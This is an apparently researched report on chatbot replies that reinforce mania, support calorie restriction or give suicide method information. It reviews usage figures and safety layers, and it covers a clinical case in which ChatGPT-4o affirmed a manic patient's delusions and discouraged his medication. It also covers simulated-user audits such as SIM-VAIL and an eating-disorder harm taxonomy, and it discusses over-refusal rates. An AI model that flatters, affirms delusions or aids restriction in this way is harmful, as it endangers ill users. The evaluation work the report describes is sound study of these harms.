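# Chatbot responses that reinforce mania, support calorie restriction or give suicide method information

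## The three harmful responses and the people at risk

Anyone in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or find a local line elsewhere through the directory Find A Helpline.

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer typed messages on almost any subject. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that the rules for medical software do not cover these chatbots, because companies do not market them as medical products. Many people still use them for emotional support. Chatbots are available at any hour and seem private, while professional care is often expensive or slow to arrive, and some people avoid it because they fear a forced stay in hospital. By some estimates, more than half of people with a mental health condition never seek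 treatment.

Some people who turn to a chatbot are seriously ill or in danger. This report covers three kinds of reply that can add to the danger: encouraging a person in a manic state, helping a person with an eating disorder to eat less, and telling a suicidal person about methods of suicide. *Technological folie à deux* reports that two of its psychiatrist authors have seen patients in their own British clinics whose chatbot use seemed to contribute to emerging mania or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). The paper cautions that such reports are poor evidence that chatbots cause the illness.

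### What the chatbot does

A response reinforces mania when it affirms a person's manic state. For example, a user who has barely slept all week says they have a plan that cannot fail and want to resign from work tomorrow, and the chatbot praises the plan and drafts the resignation letter. This is harmful because the chatbot treats a symptom as sound judgement and helps the person act on it, even though a resignation letter is harmless in itself and the reply may contain no false statements.

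A chatbot supports calorie restriction when a user who shows signs of an eating disorder asks for a stricter diet and the chatbot supplies a plan, sets a target or encourages the user. Again, the same response might be unremarkable for another user, so the danger depends heavily on who is asking.

Suicide method information is hazardous whoever reads it. This category covers responses that tell a person who may be at risk how people die by suicide or how to obtain the means. Developers can prohibit most of this content outright, but context still matters in borderline cases because novelists and prevention researchers also ask about suicide.

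In all three responses, the chatbot does something harmful, which is different from failing to offer help. A reply that expresses sympathy but never mentions a helpline is poor, but it has not reinforced mania, supported calorie restriction or given suicide method information. The large test published in August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has separate items for helping a user towards suicide and for connecting the user to human support. Axios' *AI safety gaps* (2026) reported from that test that a model may urge a user to seek support and still provide the material the user wanted, which adding a hotline number does not make safe.

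A wrong diagnosis, such as telling a healthy user that they have bipolar disorder, is an error about the user's condition and is also different from the three harmful responses. A chatbot can reinforce mania without mentioning any diagnosis, and it can correctly identify anorexia and still write a calorie-restricted diet plan.

The opposite mistake is needless refusal, which means declining a safe request, such as a student's question about how suicide prevention works. Anthropic measures this separately from harmful responses. In its single-message tests published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests about suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm. Their primer, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, was written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. The alternative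 to refusing is a safe completion, a reply that leaves out the dangerous part and helps with the rest.

### Mania, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts

Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and increased energy, typically lasting a week or more. The person needs less sleep, talks and thinks fast, may feel specially gifted or chosen, and takes risks with money, sex or work that they would normally avoid. Some people also develop delusions. Mania is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder, and most people with that disorder also have periods of depression. In bipolar II disorder, the high periods are milder, and clinicians call them hypomania.

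People with anorexia nervosa restrict food until their body weight is dangerously low, and they have an intense fear of gaining weight and a distorted sense of their own body. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the binge, for instance by vomiting or fasting. People with binge-eating disorder binge but don't regularly try to undo it. Restriction is central to anorexia but also common in bulimia, and people can be seriously ill with either without looking thin.

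Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan or intent. Clinicians distinguish passive ideation, such as a wish to be dead, from active thoughts of killing oneself. The further stages are planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people do not go through these stages in order and can move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate behaviour, as MSD Manuals' *Suicidal Behavior* explains, although it raises the later risk of suicide.

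Method information is most directly relevant to the step from thinking about suicide to planning it. Clinicians who draw up a safety plan with a patient try to limit the patient's access to the means of suicide, and a chatbot that supplies a method undermines that effort. Nobody can reliably predict who will attempt suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. The best predictors are past attempts and self-injury, and a chatbot usually has no record of either.

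The groups overlap. People with bipolar disorder can have suicidal thoughts during mania as well as depression, and suicide accounts for a sizeable share of deaths among people with anorexia.

Mania and anorexia are both often ego-syntonic, meaning that the person experiences them as part of who they are or want to be, not as a symptom. Most people with panic attacks want them to stop, but a manic person may feel more alive and clear-headed than ever before. Mania weakens people's ability to judge their own state, so a friend's worry can look like envy or small-mindedness. In anorexia, eating less can feel like an achievement, a form of control or even a moral standard, and recovery can then feel like losing part of oneself. But mania can also be agitated and miserable, and many people with anorexia both want and dread recovery.

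A user with mania or an eating disorder may ask for help with a goal, such as launching a business or tightening a diet, without mentioning an illness. The risk is implicit, meaning that a reader could infer it from what the user says but the user does not state it. People with suicidal thoughts may also hide them, but they sometimes say outright that they want to die. Software can be built to respond to that statement, but an enthusiastic request for a business plan contains nothing as explicit.

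### How a chatbot is made and where safety enters

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that predicts text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to better predict what comes next. It picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, along with the faults of the writing. Dohnány and colleagues give psychiatric stigma as an example. At this stage the model can continue almost any text but has had little training in which continuations would be unsafe.

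Post-training then shapes how it answers. In a common method, people compare or score sample replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements. The developer then uses the predicted score as a reward, adjusting the LLM to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), notes that developers now also generate training examples from written principles. Most of a model's habits of refusal and safe completion come from post-training, as does some of its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

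Post-training gives a model tendencies, not rules that an engineer could read and check. A model that responds well in the situations its developer thought of may still respond badly in one that nobody tested.

The remaining layers are outside the model and don't involve retraining it. System instructions are text that the developer places before the conversation, which the model reads along with the user's messages. Anthropic uses them to give Claude guidance on sensitive conversations. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model usually writes its own system instructions.

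Risk classifiers are separate programs that score messages for signs of danger and can trigger another response. On Anthropic's site, a small model scans conversations for possible suicidal ideation or self-harm, including in fiction, and brings up a banner with helplines for the user's country. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 summary of Google's policy, when a message looks very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a system that moves sensitive conversations to a safer model.

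The outermost layer is product features, including the crisis banner itself, age limits, parental controls and reminders to take a break. An outside app built on the same model does not necessarily have them. Meta, for example, provides a safety classifier with its Llama models but leaves it to each developer to switch on blocking or banners.

These layers do not protect equally against the three responses. Dohnány and colleagues observe that classifiers catch overt danger, such as frank suicidality, but are fairly insensitive to a belief that builds up slowly over a conversation. Several layers could therefore stop a request for a suicide method. A user who is manic or restricting calories may say nothing alarming, so protection depends much more on whether the model itself detects the risk.

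### How many people are affected

Estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health support range from 3% to 70%, according to *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which puts the figure at roughly 27%. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey of adults in which nearly a third of generative AI users did so, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress. For adolescents, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly one in five.

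Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from how they define a mental health conversation. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. It classed 0.21% as concerning mental health when it counted only real people seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when it counted any mental health content. Surveys will give far higher percentages because they count people rather than conversations, including people who may have asked for support once among hundreds of other requests.

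Signs of an emergency are much rarer. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published the estimates for ChatGPT shown below. The last column converts them into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
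| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. The rows can't be added together because one person can appear in more than one. Emotional attachment is not one of the three harmful responses, but OpenAI tracks it as a separate risk, looking for users whose attachment to the model comes at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

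To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside experts review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. Such rare conversations are hard to count because false positives can outnumber real cases, as they can when doctors screen for a rare disease. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users really show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 135 users correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so counting everyone it flags would put the share at 1.1% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between finding real cases and avoiding false positives but did not publish its own detector's error rates.

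The figures describe what users wrote, not diagnoses or harmful replies. The same post claimed that an updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesirable replies. ChatGPT has since grown to more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It is unknown whether the 2025 shares still hold, but if they do, at least 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning.

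In a somewhat newer Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300 conversations. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's lower numbers, because Anthropic's category includes any acute crisis or severely impaired capacity to cope, and it counts conversations instead of people. The study also rated Claude's behavior and found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. That figure is closer to a count of harmful replies, but only a rough one. More than 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe".

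Neither set of figures counts eating disorders separately, because OpenAI's post has no category for them and Anthropic's vulnerability scale groups every kind of crisis together. In a separate analysis of support conversations, Anthropic mentions that Claude refuses to give dangerous weight-loss advice, but only as an example of pushback, which occurs in fewer than 10% of counselling and coaching chats. Transluce's simulated users had suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and Axios listed eating disorders only as a possible later addition. A public estimate comparable to OpenAI's may not exist. Producing one would be hard because a detector would have to distinguish people with anorexia from the many others who ask a chatbot for help with a diet.

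## Responses that reinforce mania

A response reinforces mania when the conversation contains signs of a current manic or hypomanic state and the chatbot encourages that state or helps the user act on it. Any one of the following is enough:

- praise for grandiose plans or for the user's supposedly exceptional gifts;
- approval of lost sleep;
- permission for, or practical help with, risky steps such as rash spending or stopping medication;
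- reassurance that nothing is wrong, including agreement that worried friends or doctors are overreacting.

The definition covers what the chatbot wrote and what it could have inferred at the time. It does not require proof that the user got worse as a result.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has proposed four ways in which chatbots might help to bring on or prolong mania. *When the market asks no price* lists them as reinforcing elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, fuelling goal-directed activity and reducing sleep. These remain hypotheses. Sleep is included because losing it can contribute to manic symptoms as well as result from them.

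A chatbot can be warm without reinforcing mania. It can acknowledge that somebody sounds excited, or find an idea interesting, without agreeing that the idea cannot fail. Similarly, the scoring guide for chatbot replies that Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) use in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* treats validation and reassurance as concerning only in some circumstances, such as when they endorse a distorted belief or discourage the user from seeking help. "Trust your instincts" is ordinary encouragement for a nervous job applicant, but it reinforces mania if the user has barely slept for three nights and is about to invest borrowed money.

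Reinforcing mania overlaps with endorsing delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence. Some people in a manic state have grandiose delusions, such as believing they have a mission to save the world, and a chatbot that confirms the mission reinforces both the mania and the delusion. But a chatbot that agrees that the neighbours are spying on the user endorses a delusion and does not necessarily encourage mania. A test that checks only for delusional content would also miss a reply that reinforces mania by drafting a manic user's resignation letter.

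### Hard cases

Suppose the founder of a small company is sleeping very little in the week before a launch and asks a chatbot for help with the schedule. The founder is probably tired, blames the deadline and expects to catch up afterwards, whereas a manic person may need less sleep and feel rested after two hours. If nothing else suggests mania, helping with the schedule does not reinforce it, and telling the founder that they may be ill would be a mistake. The scoring guide of Weilnhammer and colleagues penalises chatbots for treating normal emotions as illness. A good reply would help with the launch and leave time for sleep, which is reasonable advice even if the chatbot has misjudged the founder's state.

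A person who mentions having bipolar disorder might ask for the same help. The diagnosis makes it more likely that an ambitious plan is a symptom, but people with bipolar disorder also have long periods without mania or depression, and many start businesses. Refusing because of the diagnosis alone would be needless. The answer should change if the person also describes current signs, such as sudden urgency, very little sleep or a decision to stop treatment. Even then, the chatbot could give a safe completion, helping to research the market but suggesting that the person not sign or pay for anything until they have talked to their doctor or a trusted friend.

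The hardest case may be a user who calls mania a gift. The user may mean this sincerely, because mania is often ego-syntonic (it feels consistent with who the person is), and some people still value parts of their manic periods after they recover. A chatbot can discuss that view with someone who is well and looking back, or who is writing a memoir. If the user is manic now, the claim usually leads to a conclusion, such as that rest and medication are for ordinary people. The chatbot can accept the user's description of how mania feels and still dispute that conclusion. Agreeing that mania is a gift to embrace would remove the user's reason to sleep or accept treatment.

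### A patient whose beliefs ChatGPT affirmed

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department in England with his partner and a friend. About a week earlier, he had taken psilocybin (the active drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Since then he had been euphoric, restless and talkative, and had slept for about five hours over six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link to AI. He had also become preoccupied with ChatGPT-4o, which he was using to make sense of his drug experience.

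Doctors prescribed the patient an antipsychotic, olanzapine, but he declined it, citing the chatbot's advice as one reason. They detained him under the Mental Health Act because he had little insight into his condition and was at risk of accidentally harming himself or others. In hospital he accepted the drug, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT. His sleep and insight improved over two weeks. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital. He was still hypomanic at first and stopped taking olanzapine there, but he recovered without becoming psychotic again.

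The patient gave his doctors a transcript that runs from shortly after he took the drugs until he was waiting in the emergency department. It contains all four kinds of reinforcement. ChatGPT affirmed his grandiose beliefs, telling him that his brain was "finally unboxed", and suggested branding and promotion for his revelations. When he reported insomnia, it answered that he was "just glowing from the inside out". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine and recommended supplements. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. That reasoning would reassure almost anyone who asked the question. His doctors found that his insight was limited and mostly concerned his lack of sleep.

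ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, telling him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But in the rest of the conversation it was highly supportive of his beliefs. Shah and Morrin found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for such support, although he might have done so in another chat that they did not see.

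The transcript is strong evidence that ChatGPT-4o gave these replies to a seriously ill person, and the patient's refusal of medication shows one way such replies could affect care. But the transcript cannot show that the chatbot caused or prolonged his mania. The drugs, the lack of sleep and several sources of stress could each have contributed, and the doctors considered the drugs the more likely cause. His recovery does not settle the question either, because he stopped using ChatGPT at about the same time as he stopped taking drugs, began treatment and started sleeping again. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He also reported that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested seeing a doctor.

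### SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether other chatbots respond like this by presenting the same kind of user to many models. They published their test, SIM-VAIL, in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which the chatbot gives a reply that looks supportive on its own but strengthens the psychological process behind the user's condition. The user then goes further, the chatbot supports that too, and the danger grows with each exchange. With a manic user, for example, praise for an ambitious plan might lead to a bigger plan and then to more praise.

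SIM-VAIL uses simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given condition. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents, or things that the user wants from the chatbot:

- confirmation of a belief;
- permission for, or help with, a risky action;
- reassurance that lets the user avoid something;
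- a close or exclusive bond with the chatbot;
- agreement that symptoms are minor;
- admiration for an extreme state.

This produced 30 user profiles. The paper's supplement shows how the intents apply to mania. One manic user treats the chatbot as a partner in ambitious plans, another questions the need for sleep and medication, and another dismisses the concerns of friends or clinicians as overreactions. Every simulated user was told to steer the conversation towards its goal without stating that goal, and never to ask for explicit instructions for self-harm, violence or illegal acts.

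Each profile talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations, 162 of them with a manic user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. A conversation could last up to ten exchanges, but it stopped earlier if Sonnet judged that it had obtained a clinically relevant failure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations against a written standard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored individual exchanges. The main measure, "concerning behaviour", runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). The researchers also scored 12 more specific aspects of mental health safety, including sycophancy, help with risky actions and glorification of symptoms.

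#### Agreement with clinicians

To check the language model's scores, the researchers asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The correlation between the doctors' ratings and the LLM judge's scores was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would be none. Between two doctors rating the same exchange, it was 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but agreement was low in both cases, so the score of any single reply is only a rough guide. Averages over many conversations are more dependable. Most of the doctors did not disclose a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who helped to design the test, separately scored a third of the whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73).

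The doctors also rated how realistic the users' messages were, judging 80% broadly plausible or genuine and 1% clearly artificial. They saw one exchange at a time, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a whole conversation resembled one with a manic person.

#### Results

Chatbots scored highest for concerning behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, lower with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and lowest with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Manic users were especially likely to get bad replies when they wanted a close bond with the chatbot, admiration for their state or agreement that it was harmless. Scores also rose more steeply over the conversation for mania and psychosis than for the other conditions. The judge scored each exchange separately, so the rise is not due to harsher scoring of longer transcripts. It could partly reflect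 simulated users pushing harder as the conversation went on.

Of the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score and Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest. The other seven were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved much like the other models towards users with obsessive-compulsive disorder but were far more dangerous than the others towards manic users.

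Claude Sonnet 4.5's result may be biased because the same model played the user and another Claude model was the judge. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that the runner-up, GPT-5, received in the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exchange-by-exchange scores are more open to bias because it graded its own replies. In a separate check, the researchers found that models score their own output about 0.9 points lower than other models do.

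As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents. These users might romanticise overwork or feel tempted to quit a job on impulse, like the founder in the hard case above. The chatbots behaved significantly better with them, so they do not respond as badly to everyone who asks for admiration or permission as they did in the main test. Users with mania propose more dangerous things as well as showing symptoms, so the comparison cannot show exactly what made the difference.

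#### Rewriting one early reply

The researchers also tested whether a single better reply could interrupt the loop. They took about 500 conversations across the five conditions and found the first reply in each that scored 7 or more. They then continued each conversation from that point in two versions, one with the original reply and one with a calmer reply written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both versions, the simulated user kept its original instructions and the chatbot being tested wrote all the later replies.

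The chatbot's next reply was safer after the rewrite. Over the following five exchanges, the concerning behaviour score averaged 0.41 points lower than in the original version, and the benefit did not fade significantly. This is evidence that a chatbot's own earlier replies contribute to the loop. But the improvement is small on a ten-point scale when the conversation has already reached 7, so correcting one reply would not make most of these conversations safe. In a related experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's preceding message instead. The chatbot's answer improved much more consistently, but developers cannot control what a manic person types.

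#### Limits

SIM-VAIL's simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail. The University of Oxford, where several of the researchers work, warned in its announcement that the results do not estimate how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use. The ranking of conditions also depends on the simulated users' profiles. If the instructions for mania were more provoking than those for obsessive-compulsive disorder, that alone would raise the mania scores.

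The researchers reached the chatbots through an API, a connection that lets software send messages directly to a model. The companies' own websites and apps add system instructions, risk classifiers and sometimes a memory of past chats, any of which could make the replies safer or more dangerous. The newest of the nine chatbots tested dates from September 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. The researchers released their code and transcripts so that others can repeat the test, but no SIM-VAIL results for later models appear to have been published.

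The study has commercial ties too. Its senior author, Matthew Nour, works for Microsoft and owns its stock, and Weilnhammer is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI. Microsoft AI also paid for the doctors' ratings, and a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute funded the simulations. The open transcripts make it easier to check for bias, but Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested, so readers cannot compare it with its competitors.

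### An audit of the ChatGPT website

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared ChatGPT's replies on its website with those from the API. Research assistants, most of them Princeton University undergraduates, copied messages from a simulated user into the website and copied the replies back. The researchers ran the same conversations through the API. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 14 scenarios, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each.

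Five of the 14 scenarios concerned mania or psychosis. In these, the model Kimi K2 simulated the user, with instructions to act like someone at the start of a manic episode and to let the chatbot's replies affect the character's mood. The user was trusting and willing to be led, but was not supposed to be the first to introduce delusional ideas. This is a gentler test than SIM-VAIL, whose users try to get a bad reply.

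Two research assistants marked every reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply across all 14 scenarios, including those about conspiracy theories and other subjects. The API tests took place in early October 2025.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, website | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-5, API |
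|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotional tone | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| All helpful behaviours | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

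On the website, ChatGPT-5's score for harmful behaviour was less than a third of ChatGPT-4o's. ChatGPT-4o did much worse through the API than on the website, and ChatGPT-5 did slightly better, so SIM-VAIL's scores may not apply to the products people use.

On the website, ChatGPT-4o's helpful behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania and psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracy theories. One possible explanation is that talk of sleeplessness and racing thoughts is a clearer sign of illness than talk of government secrets.

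Averages can hide a dangerous turn in a conversation. In one of the mania and psychosis conversations, a research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o spent the first five exchanges calming the user and recommending professional help, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. In another, run through the API, the same model went from encouraging intense work despite exhaustion to giving instructions for dangerous rituals. ChatGPT-5 sometimes shifted the other way and abruptly urged the user to get help. But it was still sycophantic, and it could fail to recognize when a user's account was implausible. One simulated user kept typing while claiming to have called a crisis line, ridden in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, and ChatGPT-5 went along with it.

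These results are suggestive at best, because there were only five relevant conversations for each version of ChatGPT. The graders also disagreed often. Their scores for harmful advice, the category closest to helping a manic person take a risk, had a correlation of only 0.09, so the low figures in that row deserve little confidence. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results with an August 2025 run of the same scenarios, in which ChatGPT-5, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, it showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour.

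### Newer models and the lack of evidence about mania

Evidence on models from 2026 comes mainly from tests of delusions. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and replayed excerpts of up to 20 messages to newer models. Each model wrote its own reply to every user message, and an LLM judge checked the replies for 16 behaviours. Two of these, endorsing a delusion and attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, could reinforce grandiosity in mania.

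In the results published in August 2026, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of its scored replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. The original replies in the logs scored 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those excerpts because they contained harmful replies, so the rerun of GPT-4o is the fairer comparison. The method is also harder on newer models because most of the earlier replies in each excerpt came from GPT-4o, and a newer model might never have let the conversation get that far. Moore and colleagues do not report separate results for mania, and one cannot tell from their logs how a model responds to a manic user without delusions.

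The Transluce test covered dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations, some with manic users. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to reinforce delusions, although some still supplied stories that encouraged delusional thinking. Axios gives no separate figure for mania, so SIM-VAIL is the main source of results for mania alone, with 18 conversations per chatbot.

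Published cases are also few and difficult to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with total insomnia, rapid speech and grandiose delusions. Her parents found thousands of messages, including some in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and periods of confusion, so a physical illness may have played a part. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 30-year-old who developed grandiose delusions and was repeatedly hospitalized after severe sleep deprivation and more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. That pace fits mania, but the entry does not record a diagnosis of mania.

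## Responses that support calorie restriction

Besides writing restrictive meal plans and setting targets, a chatbot can support calorie restriction by suggesting ways to put up with hunger or, when a user shows signs of an eating disorder, by congratulating them on skipping a meal. As with mania, the reply counts whether or not the user acts on it.

Support for calorie restriction is the hardest of the three harmful responses to define by content, because a doctor might recommend a restrictive meal plan to one person that could seriously endanger another. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) cites Brittany Matheson of Stanford University's medical school, who gives the example that a doughnut may be a bad breakfast for someone with diabetes and the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. A filter that examined only the text of a reply would have to block much ordinary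 nutrition advice or let nearly all of it through.

### One request from four people

Suppose that four people each ask a chatbot for a week of meals that will help them lose weight.

Some users are patients whose doctor and dietitian have put them on a diet, perhaps before an operation. A good reply would help the patient follow that diet, with recipes, a shopping list or ideas for cooking for the rest of the family. It would keep to the dietitian's limits and refer any change back to the dietitian. A chatbot can't check whether a doctor or dietitian is really supervising the diet, and a reply that never makes the diet stricter does less harm if no one is.

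Another case is an athlete who wants to be lighter for the racing season. Training takes a lot of energy, so a good reply would ask about the training load and the time available, suggest meals that support the training, and recommend a sports dietitian for the weight goal. The chatbot should be more cautious if the athlete mentions training through an injury or feeling guilty about rest days, because an eating disorder in an athlete can be mistaken for discipline.

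A third person says they have anorexia. The chatbot should decline to write the plan and briefly explain why, then stay in the conversation. It could ask what prompted the request, help with meals the person's treatment team has already agreed on, or draft a message to a clinician or friend. It should also offer a helpline. Neutral facts can also do harm. One psychologist told Winecoff and Klyman that people with anorexia may treat information about "normal" eating as a set of rules. Another, Savannah Erwin, said clinicians avoid arguing with the logic of the disorder. If a patient asks why they need to eat so much, a clinician might respond to the uncertainty behind the question and ask what nourishing themselves would mean.

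The last person has anorexia and hides it. Their message may still contain cues, such as guilt after eating, fear of eating with other people or slang from pro-anorexia forums. The chatbot should then respond much as it would to a disclosure, without announcing a diagnosis. If it contains no cues, the message is identical to one from a healthy dieter. The safest useful reply would then describe regular, balanced meals, set no numerical target, mention that general guidance does not suit everyone, and ask what the person hopes to change.

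A healthy dieter who receives that last reply gets less than they asked for, but the experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed disagreed on whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told them that a chatbot's answer might match the guidelines for the general population and still be "just wrong for this population".

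### Seven kinds of harm

Winecoff works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation in Washington, and Klyman is a researcher at Stanford. They set out to list the ways in which generative AI could harm people who have an eating disorder or are vulnerable to one. Their taxonomy has seven categories:

| Kind of harm | Examples |
|---|---|
| Generalised diet and health advice | "Healthy" diet plans, calorie estimates or weight ranges for an unknown reader |
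| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Advice on purging, suppressing hunger or losing weight dangerously fast |
| Supporting concealment | Advice on hiding restriction, purging or weight loss from family or carers |
| Creating "thinspiration" | Images of idealised thin bodies, or aspirational accounts of a day's eating |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing with harsh self-criticism, or rating the user's looks |
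| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Workouts or relaxation exercises that dwell on particular body parts |
| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Implying that only thin, white, young women have them |

Calorie restriction falls mainly under two categories, generalised advice and the encouragement of disordered behaviours. Winecoff and Klyman acknowledge that the content of these categories overlaps and that a chatbot will often struggle to tell a routine question from a disordered one. They keep the categories separate because the psychological effects differ. A user can move from one to the other by starting with a sincere question about nutrition and then asking for something more extreme.

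To build the taxonomy, the two researchers interviewed 15 people, mostly clinicians and academic researchers, along with a dietitian, an advocate and two specialists in online communities. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how patients used AI and the kinds of exchange the interviewee considered dangerous. Winecoff then labelled passages in the transcripts. Some labels, such as restriction and purging, came from existing knowledge of eating disorders. Others described problems that earlier research had not named, such as a chatbot joining in a user's brooding. The researchers grouped the labels into categories and sent a draft to the interviewees, who checked their quotations and commented on the interpretation.

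The clinicians supplied most of the ideas and reviewed the result, while Winecoff and Klyman set the boundaries between categories. The researchers began recruiting through their own contacts. They did not seek out people for their personal experience of an eating disorder, partly because discussing triggering AI replies might have put those people at risk.

The taxonomy is useful because many safety tests have barely covered diets. Winecoff and Klyman note that the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but excluded dieting advice and negative body image. Other schemes put eating disorders under self-harm, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model answers a request for a meal plan.

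The appendix to Winecoff and Klyman's paper gives individual examples from public systems. On 7 July 2025, Grok gave guidance on extreme weight-loss tactics after the user disclosed an unhealthy intent. On 17 December 2024, Gemini gave advice on hiding restricted eating. Winecoff and Klyman did not test either system systematically, and their taxonomy does not show how common the harms are.

### Tessa and the early tests

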